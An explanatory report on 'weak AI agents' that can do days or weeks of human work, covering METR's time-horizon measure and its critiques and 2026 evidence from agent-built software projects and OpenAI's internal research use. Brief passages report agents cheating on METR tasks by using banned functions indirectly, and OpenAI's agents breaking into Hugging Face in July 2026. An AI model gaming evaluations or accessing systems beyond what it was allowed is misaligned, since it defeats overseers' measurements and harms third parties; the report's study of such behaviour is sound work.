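# Weak AI agents: systems that can do days or weeks of human work but not months, and their expected effects

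## What is meant by a weak AI agent?

A weak AI agent is an AI system that can finish work that would take a skilled person days or weeks, but not months. Some forecasters expect a period when the best available AI systems are weak agents. They expect office workers to hand these agents large parts of their jobs, and they expect that experience to change how much people and institutions let AI do without supervision.

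Moving a company's billing records to a new system takes a developer about a week. The developer matches the fields in the old database to those in the new one, writes programs to convert the records, runs them on a copy, compares the totals for every customer and tracks down the mismatches. The goal stays the same throughout, and at the end anyone can check whether the balances agree. Changing how the company charges its customers takes many months. Somebody has to settle new prices with the sales team and the lawyers, get the software built, move customers over in batches, and revise the plan when some of the first batch complain or leave. For most of that time, nobody knows whether the early decisions were right.

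A limit stated in months depends partly on how long the work takes and partly on how messy it is. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, the journalist Timothy Lee (2026) describes features of real work that most tests of AI leave out: tasks connect to other tasks, other people get involved, goals shift, and colleagues may disagree about whether the result is good. A week's job can have all of these features while a much longer one has few. For example, *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, a late-2025 post from the AI safety group Redwood Research, mentions rewriting the compiler for the programming language Rust from scratch, a huge project whose result engineers can test fairly easily. Still, a longer project gives goals more time to shift and usually involves more people.

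### Agents, autonomy and delegation

*Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) surveyed the field and found no agreed definition of an AI agent. OpenAI's definition stresses that the system accomplishes tasks independently on the user's behalf, while Anthropic's stresses that a language model directs its own process and use of tools. This report uses what the definitions have in common and defines an AI agent as a language model that works towards a goal over many steps, using tools such as a code editor, a browser or email. For example, a model that logs in to billing software, writes conversion programs, reads the error messages and tries again is an agent, but a chatbot that only answers a question about the software is not.

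Task length means the working time a skilled person needs, not the time the AI takes. The evaluation nonprofit METR popularized this measure with its "time horizon", the task length at which it predicts an agent will succeed at a given rate. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a week-long task may well take an agent a day or less. Repetition does not make a task longer. METR counts a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. By the same logic, migrating a million billing records is the same length of task as migrating a thousand if the same conversion program handles both.

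Autonomy is how much an agent may do before a person must approve, check or correct it. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) treats it as a design decision separate from capability. A developer can make a very capable agent stop for feedback at regular intervals, or let a less capable one run alone on a simple, well-defined job. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) sets out five grades, from a system that automates a single task while a person directly oversees everything else to one that performs all tasks with no oversight or control. An agent's ability to finish a week of work therefore does not determine how long people will, or should, let it work unsupervised.

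Delegation means giving an agent a task and some autonomy in carrying it out. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, argue that it transfers authority and responsibility as well as dividing up work, and that somebody has to answer for the outcome. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) adds that people instruct agents in vague everyday language, and so hand over much of the discretion about how to do the work. An agent told to "move our billing records by Friday" has to decide whether to delete apparent duplicates, or whether to write to customers whose addresses are missing. Tomašev and colleagues would put stricter controls on irreversible steps like these than on drafting an email or flagging a record. A week-long task can easily include both kinds of step.

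### Where the stage begins and ends

If a working day is 8 hours, a week 40 and a month 160, the weak-agent stage covers tasks that take a person roughly 8 to 160 hours, a twentyfold range. Where a given agent falls in that range depends on several choices that the terms "days," "weeks" and "months" don't specify.

Whether an agent counts as weak depends partly on whose time is used to measure the task. The people METR hires to time its tasks are skilled professionals with about five years of relevant experience on average, but they start each task without prior context, and METR likens them to new hires or freelance contractors. A specialist who already has that context can be much quicker. The technology writer Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, reports an estimated gap of up to tenfold. At that ratio, a task that takes the contractor 40 hours takes the specialist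 half a day, so an agent that can just manage it qualifies as a weak AI agent by the contractor's time but falls short by the specialist's. METR (2026) also noted that different conventions for calculating human times could shift its results by a factor of more than 1.25. The specialist's time is often the better measure for estimating effects on office work, since an employer is usually comparing the agent with an employee who already knows the files.

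The kind of work matters at least as much, so a claim that agents can do "a week of work" means little unless it specifies the work. A verifiable task is one whose result a computer can check quickly, such as code that must pass tests. A judgment task is one whose quality must be judged by an informed person or becomes clear only with time. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR gave models one such judgment task, designing new evaluations of AI, and that its staff considered none of the designs useful. Results vary widely even within one profession. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), which covers the company's own research, reports that agents working alone succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring model training, 35% of those that involved launching it, and 25% of those that involved writing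 the code that serves finished models.

Whether an agent counts as weak also depends on the success rate required. In late 2025, Redwood Research extended METR's trend to the end of 2026 and projected time horizons of 16 hours at 50% success and 3 hours at 80%. Progress has since outpaced both projections, but an agent with those horizons would have counted as a weak agent at the 50% rate and not at the 80% rate. The 50% rate is also an average over tasks that can differ widely in how often the agent succeeds. When METR ran OpenAI's GPT-5 on tasks close to its time horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, the agent succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A manager who can tell these groups apart gets far more from such an agent than one who knows only the average.

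Finally, people disagree about how much human help an agent can get and still count as having completed a task. Good employees ask questions when instructions are unclear, so it would be odd to fail an agent for doing the same. A sensible rule would let people give the agent information that only the client has, since any contractor would need it, but not do part of the work, such as finding and fixing the agent's errors.

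Human help also complicates the upper limit. The AI researcher Richard Ngo (2023) points out in *Clarifying and predicting AGI* that very long projects almost always break down into parts that do not require a grasp of the whole. A manager who divides a six-month project into week-long pieces might get weak AI agents to do most of it. The limit applies to an agent that receives the entire project. The manager still has to choose the pieces and notice when they no longer fit together, which the agents cannot do for a months-long project.

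### "Weak AI" and narrow AI

"Weak AI agent" is a descriptive label with no recognised inventor, and it can be confused with the older term "weak AI". In 1980 the American philosopher John Searle used "weak AI" for the view that computers are useful tools for studying the mind, and "strong AI" for the claim that a suitably programmed computer actually has a mind. In "weak AI agent", "weak" refers to the length of the tasks the agent can finish, which does not show whether it has a mind or understanding in Searle's sense.

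Many later writers use "weak AI" to mean narrow AI, a system limited to one kind of task. *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (2025) treats "weak" and "narrow" as synonyms. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) gives chess computers and route planners as examples of weak AI, and sees chatbots that can discuss many subjects as a sign that strong AI is becoming a reality. By that definition, a weak AI agent, as this report uses the term, is closer to strong AI than to weak AI, since it may write code, read a contract and send emails in one job.

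"Weak" refers only to the length of the work, and a weak agent can still outperform people at shorter tasks. Ngo expected the first systems that match experts on tasks of a given length to be far better than any human at tasks a hundredth as long, such as 24-minute tasks for a system that matches experts on 40-hour ones.

### Other definitions that use human time

Ngo's remark comes from his t-AGI framework. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, the usual name for AI with abilities as broad as a person's. A system is a t-AGI if it beats most human experts on most cognitive tasks when the experts have time t to do each task. Ngo's one-day tasks include negotiating business deals, developing new apps and reviewing scientific papers. His one-month tasks include founding a startup, supervising large projects and writing a new operating system. He gives no examples for a week, but a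 weak AI agent's abilities would fall somewhere between the two lists.

But t-AGI sets a much higher bar. It requires a system to beat most experts at most cognitive tasks, whereas a weak AI agent need only do the job acceptably at some stated rate, and may be good at software and little else. A commenter on Ngo's post doubted that tasks could be ranked so neatly by how long they take people. Summarising a 10,000-page book and inventing a new kind of lidar, a laser-based distance sensor, might each take a person a month, yet the commenter expected language models to manage the summary soon but never the invention without new algorithmic breakthroughs. Ngo conceded that AI would not become able to do all month-long tasks at once, but still expected the dates to be closer together than people would otherwise suppose. The idea of a weak-agent stage depends on his being at least roughly right.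 If AI becomes able to do some tasks years before others that take people just as long, fields such as programming and contract law will reach that stage at different times.

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, suggested a narrower test while arguing with a sceptic about how soon advanced AI would come. His test describes an agent that often succeeds at messy software tasks that take a skilled person a week, asks whoever set the task to clear up ambiguities, and does plenty of debugging along the way. This is close to a weak AI agent at the 40-hour mark, except that it covers only software and the tasks are messy. The sceptic was willing to change position if an agent could do realistic tasks of 8 to 16 hours, but objected that a competent agent must also resist being fooled, whether by other people's bad but convincing ideas or by its own reasoning. Greenblatt replied that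 automating AI research might not require this. It matters more in office work, where few employers would keep an agent that migrated the billing records perfectly and then paid a forged invoice, even though it could handle long tasks.

"Powerful AI", as Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, describes it in *The Adolescence of Technology* and an earlier essay, is much more capable than a weak AI agent, although it too can take on tasks lasting "hours, days, or weeks". It is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, runs in millions of copies, and works at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed.

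It is also unclear whether "weeks" refers to human working time or the system's running time. The earlier essay compares the system to a smart employee who goes away and does the job, which suggests human working time. If "weeks" means running time, a system working continuously for one week at ten times human speed would do 1,680 hours of human work. That is more than ten working months, far past the upper limit of the weak-agent stage.

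On either reading, a system needs more than the ability to do weeks of work to count as powerful AI. Redwood Research examined what Anthropic's forecast of powerful AI by early 2027 would require by working backwards from March 2027 and adapting the schedule of AI 2027, a well-known scenario of rapid progress. In the resulting timeline, agents usually complete two-week engineering tasks by June 2026 and tasks of many months by September, half a year before powerful AI. Redwood gave the forecast only about a 6% chance of coming true, but the timeline is useful because it puts weak AI agents well before powerful AI even if progress is very fast.

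### Three separate claims

The expectation described at the start combines three claims, any of which could be false while the others are true. The claim about arrival is that agents can complete tasks that would take a person days or weeks, at a useful success rate, and across enough kinds of work to matter outside software. Tests and trials can settle this claim if they state whose working time they use to measure task length, which tasks they include, what success rate they count as useful, and how much help the agents get.

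The claim about spread is that office workers will give such tasks to agents. Economists call the spread of a capability into ordinary use "diffusion", and it lags behind the first demonstration. An agent may be able to do the billing migration, but the company may never ask it to, because the records are confidential or because checking a week of the agent's work would take someone most of a week.

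The claim about attitudes is that working alongside these agents will change how much autonomy people will grant them. Widespread use might not have that effect, since a firm could run thousands of agents and still approve every payment by hand. Attitudes can also change for reasons unrelated to office work. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and OpenAI reports that its researchers' shift towards safety work sped up significantly after it responded to the incident. It is also unclear whether people would grant agents more autonomy or less. Some people who write about AI safety hope that half-competent agents will alert the public to the risks of more capable ones, but months of good results from an agent could just as easily persuade its users to stop checking its work.

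## How do researchers measure how long a task an AI can do?

Most claims that agents can do hours or days of work are based on METR's time horizon. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* because AI systems were mastering each new test too quickly for any single test to show several years of progress. They used human working time to compare models as far apart as GPT-2, from 2019, and the agents of 2025 on one scale.

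David Rein, one of the paper's authors, gave another reason in a podcast interview, AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*. By 2025 models could solve olympiad maths problems that very few people can, yet they still struggled with tasks not much harder than booking a flight. A scale that ranks problems by how few people can solve them would not show that weakness. Rein hoped that working time would be closer to the number of actions a job requires. The host, Daniel Filan, noted the drawback that people who know how to solve a simple differential equation may need no longer than people multiplying two-digit numbers, so the scale treats the two problems as equally long.

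### From tasks to a curve

METR starts with tasks that a program can score and that a person can do from written instructions, without knowing a particular company or its code. The original suite, Time Horizon 1.0, had 170 tasks. Sixty-six were single steps that take seconds, such as picking out the shell script from four file names. Another 97 took people between a minute and 30 hours. Fixing the input files of a molecular simulation took nine minutes, writing a script to convert data from one format to another took 56 minutes, and making a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster took eight hours. The remaining seven were machine-learning research problems of eight hours each.

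Next, METR times skilled people on the tasks. Kwa and colleagues used more than 800 attempts, totaling 2,529 hours. They set each task's length to the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts only, which limits the effect of one very slow worker. If two people take 2 hours and 18 hours, the geometric mean is 6 hours, while the ordinary average is 10. For 21 tasks without usable timings, METR's researchers estimated the length themselves.

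The agents then attempt the same tasks. An agent consists of a model and a "scaffold", the software that runs the model's commands and returns the results. According to its page on time horizons, METR currently runs each agent six times on every task, with limits on time and on the amount of text the model may process. Language models and keyword searches flag runs in which the agent may have cheated, and human reviewers decide whether to change the score. Some cheating is hard for software to catch. For example, in a research problem that banned certain functions, models sometimes used them indirectly. METR scores every run as a success or a failure. For tasks with a sliding score, it bases the pass mark on what people achieved.

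Success falls as tasks get longer. In spring 2025, according to METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, the best models succeeded almost every time on tasks under four minutes and less than 10% of the time on tasks over about four hours. METR describes this decline with a logistic curve:

p = σ(β × (ln h − ln t)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here p is the probability of success, t is the task's length in human time, h is the agent's 50% time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls. The same formula is easier to use by hand in terms of odds:

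odds of success = (h / t)^β

Suppose an agent completes 80% of one-hour tasks and 20% of 16-hour tasks. Its odds of success are 4 to 1 on the shorter tasks and 1 to 4 on the longer ones. The odds fall 16-fold as tasks become 16 times longer, so β is 1. The 50% time horizon is four hours, where the odds are even, and the 80% time horizon is one hour. The curve also predicts success on 94% of 15-minute tasks and 9% of 40-hour tasks.

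An agent with the same 50% horizon but a β of 0.5 would have an 80% horizon of only 15 minutes, yet the curve would predict success on 24% of 40-hour tasks. In general, the horizon for any success rate p is h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β), which at 80% is h × (1/4)^(1/β) (METR, 2026).

Real results don't fall exactly on a curve, so METR uses the values of h and β that make the observed successes and failures most probable. Tasks that closely resemble others in the suite get less weight. METR then repeats the fit on thousands of random resamples of the tasks and runs, and the spread of the results gives the 95% interval around each horizon estimate.

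Researchers use the logistic curve for convenience, and no theory of how agents fail requires it. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) applied METR's method to maths puzzles and compared the logistic curve with one in which success decays exponentially with the time humans need. The two analyses ranked the models in much the same order and gave horizons of similar size. The horizons depended on the puzzles and on the people whose times set the scale, so they are not fixed properties of the models.

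### What the hours do not mean

A time horizon measures how long tasks take people, not how long an agent can run unattended, and a series of short tasks does not count as a long one. Horizons also vary by type of work. Thomas Kwa, the original paper's lead author, wrote in a note for METR that horizons for maths were similar to those for software, but that horizons for using a computer by looking at its screen were 40 to 100 times shorter. He put Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes. Even within software, the time a task takes people sometimes predicts little about whether a model can do it. OpenAI found that the price of a freelance programming job, which should roughly track the hours it takes, did not correlate with whether a model could do it, and Kwa did not know why.

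A manager also cannot hand over every task shorter than the horizon and expect to save all the time those tasks would take a person. Kwa noted that an agent with twice the horizon might need half as many corrections, but each would probably take longer because the agent would be failing in more complicated ways.

### The record to spring 2026

GPT-2, released in 2019, had a 50% time horizon of two seconds. It could not operate METR's tools, so METR tested it only on the shortest tasks and gave it zero on the rest. The table shows the time horizons of later models through spring 2026. The first four rows use METR's estimates from January 2026. Lee reported the interval for Claude Opus 4.6, and the last row comes from The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*.

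| Model | Released or tested | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes | 2 to 7 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | late 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | March 2026 | at least 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 hours |

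At 80% success, Claude Mythos Preview's horizon was 3 to 4 hours.

GPT-5's time horizon of 3.6 hours is longer than the 2 hours 17 minutes METR first published because METR changed its tasks. In January 2026 it replaced the original suite with Time Horizon 1.1, which has 228 tasks. METR added 73 tasks and removed 15, and the number that take a person eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. GPT-5's estimate rose by 55%, while the estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%. The new tasks account for most of the resulting drop in the doubling time since 2023, from 165 days to 131. The doubling time since 2019 stayed at about 196 days. The long-term trend is therefore more reliable than any claim about a recent acceleration, which depends on fewer models and on which tasks METR includes.

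By then the new suite already had too few hard tasks. METR (2026) described it as nearly saturated in a February progress report. In May, when METR published the result for Claude Mythos Preview, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Time Horizon 1.1 has few tasks that long and none over 30 hours. To find the task length at which an agent succeeds half the time, METR needs plenty of tasks on which the agent usually fails. METR had also timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the rest.

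The longest tasks are also probably shorter than their labeled lengths. According to METR, the time one person takes on a task is usually within a factor of three of the task's true length, and an estimate is usually within a factor of four. With errors this large, many of the tasks labeled as longest are ones whose length somebody overestimated. METR's rough correction for these errors would lower Claude Opus 4.6's 12-hour result by 25 to 40%.

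With so little data on long tasks, results on short tasks can shift the estimate in unexpected ways. When METR counted all of Opus 4.6's failures on tasks under 15 minutes as successes, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Those few failures had made the fitted curve flatter, and a flatter curve crosses 50% at a longer task length. Leaving out METR's public tasks cut the horizon to 7 hours 11 minutes, mainly because they included a handful of research problems on which the model had done very well.

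Lee quotes Rein on Opus 4.6: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." Some users of the data now leave out the longest horizons. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a paper on the economics of coding agents, fits its trend lines only to models with horizons of 16 hours or less.

### Objections to the method

Using newcomers' times makes tasks look longer than they would be for an employee. METR measured this effect on a few small problems in its own code. Outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained the code. For example, a maintainer added simple comments to ten files in less than five minutes, while a contractor took 93 minutes. The experiment supports METR's view that a horizon reflects a newcomer's time, since the agents' success rates fitted the contractors' times much better than the maintainers'. The gap is probably smaller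 on long jobs, because an hour spent learning an unfamiliar codebase is most of the time needed for a five-minute fix but a small share of a week's work.

METR's tasks are also tidier than most real work. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that a program scores the result, nobody else is involved, resources are rarely scarce, a single mistake seldom ruins the outcome, and nothing changes unless the agent changes it. They rated their tasks on 16 such features and found that agents did worse on the messier tasks but improved at a similar pace on messy and tidy ones. In *Against the METR graph*, the writer Nathan Witkin argues that the low success rate matters more than the pace. No model in the original study succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half of the tasks, and he thinks METR should have made this its main result. Those models date from early 2025 or before, so the 30% is out of date,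 but the objection still applies to anyone who reads a horizon as a measure of office work. METR's answer supports the growth rate, but it doesn't show that an agent with a 16-hour horizon can do 16 hours of messy work.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argues in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that reliability is the main weakness of current AI, and that a graph requiring only 50% success does not address it. METR also publishes horizons at 80% success. In the original study, these were 4 to 6 times shorter than the 50% horizons but doubled at almost the same rate, every 204 days compared with 207. Measuring a 99% horizon would be much harder. Kwa estimates that it would take around 300 highly varied tasks at each length, with hardly any faulty ones. If mistakes in the instructions made 2% of the tasks impossible, no agent could reach 99% at any length.

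Even the 80% figures are uncertain. METR fits one curve with two parameters, so a change in results at one end of the curve can also shift the 80% point. When METR tried other reasonable curves, the 80% horizons of recent models rose by up to 100%. Jonas Moss (2026) concluded in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* that METR's 80% horizons are instead about ten times too long, because they describe a task of typical difficulty and ignore how much difficulty varies among tasks of the same length.

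A 50% success rate is more useful when the work is easy to check. If a test suite immediately shows whether the work is right, an employer loses little by letting the agent try and discarding the failures. Retrying helps less than one might expect, because an agent that has failed a task once will often fail it again. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that when an agent attempted the same task several times, all its attempts had the same outcome in 83% of cases. If the attempts were independent and succeeded at the rate METR's curve predicts, the figure would be about 60%.

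Witkin's most serious complaint is that METR timed too few people. He calculates about three successful attempts per task in the middle part of the suite, by people recruited mainly through METR staff's professional networks. They were also paid by the hour, which could reward slow work. METR did pay bonuses for speed, and Kwa and colleagues worry about the opposite bias, because the payment scheme encouraged people to guess or give up on hard tasks and only successes counted. When they applied their own method to the people, they got a human time horizon of about 1.5 hours, although METR was paying for up to eight hours per task. They consider that figure artificially low.

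METR responds that its tasks range in length by a factor of about 10,000, so mistiming individual tasks by a factor of two or three barely affects the long-run trend. That is convincing for the trend from seconds to hours, but much less so for any one model's result or for progress within a single year. *How to game the METR plot* points out that the best models of 2025 had horizons between one and four hours, a range in which the original suite had only 14 tasks. Kwa concedes that because most of the longer tasks have no human timings, a consistent error in estimating their lengths could have distorted the apparent acceleration in 2025.

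Witkin also suspects that models saw some answers in training, because about a third of the tasks in the collection used for the middle part of the suite have public solutions. METR counts about 15% of the Time Horizon 1.1 tasks as public. Excluding these tasks changed most models' 50% horizons by no more than 10%. Opus 4.6 was the one large exception, and Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks.

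### Equal multiples are not equal steps

To draw its curve, METR assumes that each doubling of the time a human needs makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian, two statisticians at Berkeley, tested this assumption in October 2026 using METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AIs. They estimated each task's difficulty based on which AIs had solved it. They then used a spline, a flexible curve, rather than a straight line to trace how difficulty rises with the logarithm of human time.

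The line was nearly straight except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it was almost flat. A 30-minute task was hardly more difficult for AI than a 2-minute one. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases and look the same size on METR's chart. When Nguyen and Fithian predicted results on tasks they had withheld, their method beat the straight-line version on all 12 of their measures.

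The correction matters most for models of the GPT-4 era, which had horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. For the strongest models, the old and new curves are nearly the same, and Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially. They also gave each AI an ability score that was not converted into human time, and after rescaling, these scores matched METR's published horizons almost exactly. METR's chart may therefore be a good record of how much AI has improved, even where its labels in minutes and hours are inaccurate.

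A forecast about week-long work depends on the labels. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why the straight line should continue beyond the longest tasks in the suite. If difficulty rises slowly between day-long and week-long tasks, agents that can do a day's work could soon do a week's work. If it rises steeply, they could be stuck at a day or two for much longer. METR's data up to 30 hours cannot show which is true.

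### Measuring days and weeks

Time Horizon 1.1 has no task over 30 hours, so it covers only the bottom of the weak-agent stage's range of 8 to 160 hours. The interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from well under a working day to more than a week and a half, so METR could not say with confidence whether that model had entered the stage. Claude Mythos Preview is the first model in the table whose whole interval lies above eight hours. On tidy software tasks, measured by a newcomer's working time, it was a weak AI agent in spring 2026 at 50% success but not at 80%.

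Statements from this period about week-long tasks are extrapolations. Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of 12 hours and an 80% horizon of a little over an hour, which imply a slope (β) of about 0.6. Extending that curve to 40-hour tasks, which METR had never given the model, gives a success rate of about one in three.

Longer tests are expensive. At the $50 to $100 an hour that METR paid, having three people do one 40-hour task would cost $6,000 to $12,000 before bonuses, and some of them would fail the task. METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), does include much longer tasks, though Newsroom America describes their lengths as estimates.

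The boundary between weeks and months is harder to test than the one between hours and days, and more money would not entirely solve the problem. Most projects that take a person months involve other people, while all of METR's tasks are self-contained. Kwa asks whether an AI with a three-year horizon could replace someone on a three-year project if it got the usual feedback from a manager, or only if it could do the whole job alone. He says the question has no right answer, since none of METR's tasks involved a continuing exchange with a person.

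## Can AI agents now do days or weeks of work?

AI agents can now complete software projects that would take a person days, and sometimes weeks, if the goal is clear and the result is quick to check. They do much worse on the everyday workplace tasks people give them. Even at OpenAI, where researchers use unreleased models, an agent working alone finishes only about a third of the research tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

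### Longer tests

By spring 2026 METR had too few long tasks to test the best models properly. According to Newsroom America, its 20 November update adds tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer, as well as more open-ended ones. Reports of the update put the best models' time horizons at about a working week and the doubling time at 3.6 months, compared with the 4.3 months (131 days) METR calculated in January. Even with these additions, Kinniment and colleagues describe these capabilities in the update's title as "getting harder to measure".

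In January 2026, METR researcher Cotra predicted that the longest 50% horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance of more than about 40 hours, or a working week (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026). Within two months, METR had estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at 12 hours, and Cotra no longer found it plausible that agents would still fail half of all 24-hour tasks in December. Cotra did not take the 12-hour figure literally and paid more attention to the raw results. The test suite had 19 software tasks that METR thought would take people more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least once and four reliably.

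Benjamin Todd, the founder of the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours, reached a similar figure by estimating task lengths from Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general score for AI models. According to Naam's *The Real World vs the Graphs*, the result was 30 to 40 hours for the most powerful models available. The estimate assumes that the old relationship between the index and METR's horizons still holds for much longer tasks, so it is weaker support than it looks.

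The exact number of hours is not very important here. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed METR's data to test how much errors in the human times could distort the results. If METR had consistently timed people who were unusually fast or slow, the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Counting people's failed attempts as well as successful ones would raise the horizons by 28 to 47%. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. An error of a factor of 2.3 would turn a 40-hour horizon into anything from 17 to 92 hours, all within the weak-agent stage.

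Requiring a higher success rate changes the answer more. If 80% horizons are still 4 to 6 times shorter than 50% horizons, an agent with a 40-hour horizon at 50% has a horizon of 7 to 10 hours at 80%, which is at the bottom of the weak AI agent stage. For this sort of task, employers already have a weak AI agent if they can discard failed attempts, but if they need four successes out of five, the agent can do about a day's work.

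The agents did worse on METR's judgment tasks. Models failed to design an evaluation that METR's staff found useful, and they scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. According to Newsroom America, newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 are "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, while those of a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". Apparently a design can pass METR's bar even if its staff wouldn't want to use it. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish. A program can score thousands of attempts at a coding problem overnight, but an expert has to read every proposed evaluation. The working-week horizon is therefore good evidence only about verifiable tasks.

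### Large projects that agents have finished

During 2026, engineers also used agents on real projects far longer than any task in METR's suite. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (July 2026), Jarred Sumner describes one of the fastest, a port of Bun, a tool he created for running JavaScript programs. With one engineer supervising, Claude translated about 535,000 lines of code from the programming language Zig to Rust in 11 days. A person translating 500 lines every working day would have needed more than four years. Anthropic, which makes Claude, had bought Bun in December 2025, so this is a company's account of its own product.

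A port is unusually easy to check. The old program already does what the new one should do, so engineers can run both on the same inputs and look for differences. This catches many mistakes, though it does not prove that the new code is easy to maintain or that it behaves well in situations nobody tried. A port is also easy to divide, because an agent can translate much of the code one file at a time. Repeating a short task many times does not make it a long task, so a large part of the Bun port counts as many short tasks. The longest tasks in it were probably the parts that connect the files.

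GitHub, the code-hosting company, rebuilt the software that runs its Copilot agent in about three and a half months, according to *The Codebase Rewrite is Back*, published by the newsletter Engineer's Codex in November 2026. The new version has more than 800,000 lines of Rust. One engineer led most of the work, with support from a team. The engineer estimated that the AI cost about $120,000, or 15 cents a line, excluding salaries, and that the job would once have taken a whole team a year or two.

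That estimate is the engineer's own, and no team built the same software without AI for comparison. Even if it is right, GitHub's project does not show that an agent can do months of work, because a person stayed with it from beginning to end while the agents wrote most of the code. We would expect this from Ngo's point about long projects, with a human keeping track of the whole and agents doing the parts.

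The third example requires less trust in the people reporting it. Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced in October 2026 that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries. A separate program checks every logical step in these long proofs and rejects any proof that contains a mistake, so nobody has to read them line by line. In some libraries, Claude first had to fix bugs that would have made the property false.

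People still have to check that the proof is about the right thing. In one of Anthropic's examples, a library for RISC-V computer chips, the proof shows only that single-threaded test programs built from the library cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. Anthropic compares the work with the verification of seL4, the core of an operating system, which took 20 person-years. The comparison gives some idea of how slow such work used to be, but the seL4 team proved that the whole kernel behaves as specified, which is a much stronger result than the absence of one kind of crash. Anthropic's project also consists of 123 separate jobs. The figure that matters for the weak-agent stage is how long each job would have taken an expert, and that must vary a lot from library to library.

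Earlier projects had also gone better than the agents' time horizons would have suggested. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* mentions that by early 2026 agents had written a web browser and a C compiler and ported a very large game, though the results had faults. Each of these jobs would take a person many weeks or months. All of them came with a detailed specification, and most had existing tests. An agent with good tests can try something, see that it failed and try again hundreds of times without asking anyone.

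The finished projects are strong evidence that agents can do weeks of well-specified software work when a capable engineer is available. They don't show how often agents succeed, because companies seldom write about the projects they abandon.

### What happens inside OpenAI

OpenAI has published figures on a wider range of work, including many failures. In September 2026 it announced that, by its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern", a goal it had set the previous autumn. It uses "intern" to mean a system that works under people's direction on clearly specified research tasks, some of which would take an experienced researcher a few days.

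Such a system is a weak AI agent, at least for some tasks. But the definition does not specify how often the system must succeed or how much direction it may receive. Most of the evidence OpenAI published with the announcement is about how much its researchers use agents. By mid-August, its research organization was running agents for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. Until June, the agents had run for less total time than the people worked.

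By October, use had grown to 5.7 agent workdays per researcher per calendar day, 11 times as much as in May, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026). The median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at OpenAI's customer prices, up from $1,500 in September, and the heaviest tenth of users each used about $23,000 or more. By mid-October, more than two thirds of researchers had at least four agents running at once, and more than a tenth had at least 16, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

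Those hours count time spent running, whether or not the agent finishes anything, so a night spent repeating the same mistake adds a full workday to the total. They do suggest that researchers find the agents worth running, as do two surveys. In one, 27 of 28 researchers preferred working with OpenAI's newest internal model to having a mid-career engineer plus a model from 2024. In the other, researchers said how much they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answers were 40% of their team's staff or, alternatively, 30% of its computing power.

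OpenAI's success rates are more direct evidence. From March to October, the estimated share of tasks that agents completed on their own rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for those that would take four to eight. These task lengths are estimates rather than measured times. For its September report, OpenAI had an AI system review records of the agents' work, estimate how long each task would have taken a person and decide whether the agent had succeeded, leaving out cases where the outcome was unclear. OpenAI also warns that part of the improvement may come from changes in what researchers delegate. If they learn which tasks their agents are bad at and stop delegating them, the success rate will rise even if the agents stay the same.

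Researchers also intervened at least once in over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the six months before the September report. Some of that help may have been information that any contractor would need, but some may have been part of the job, such as finding the agent's bug. OpenAI's figure doesn't separate the two kinds of help, so the success rate relevant to this report is probably between the rate for agents working alone and the rate with help.

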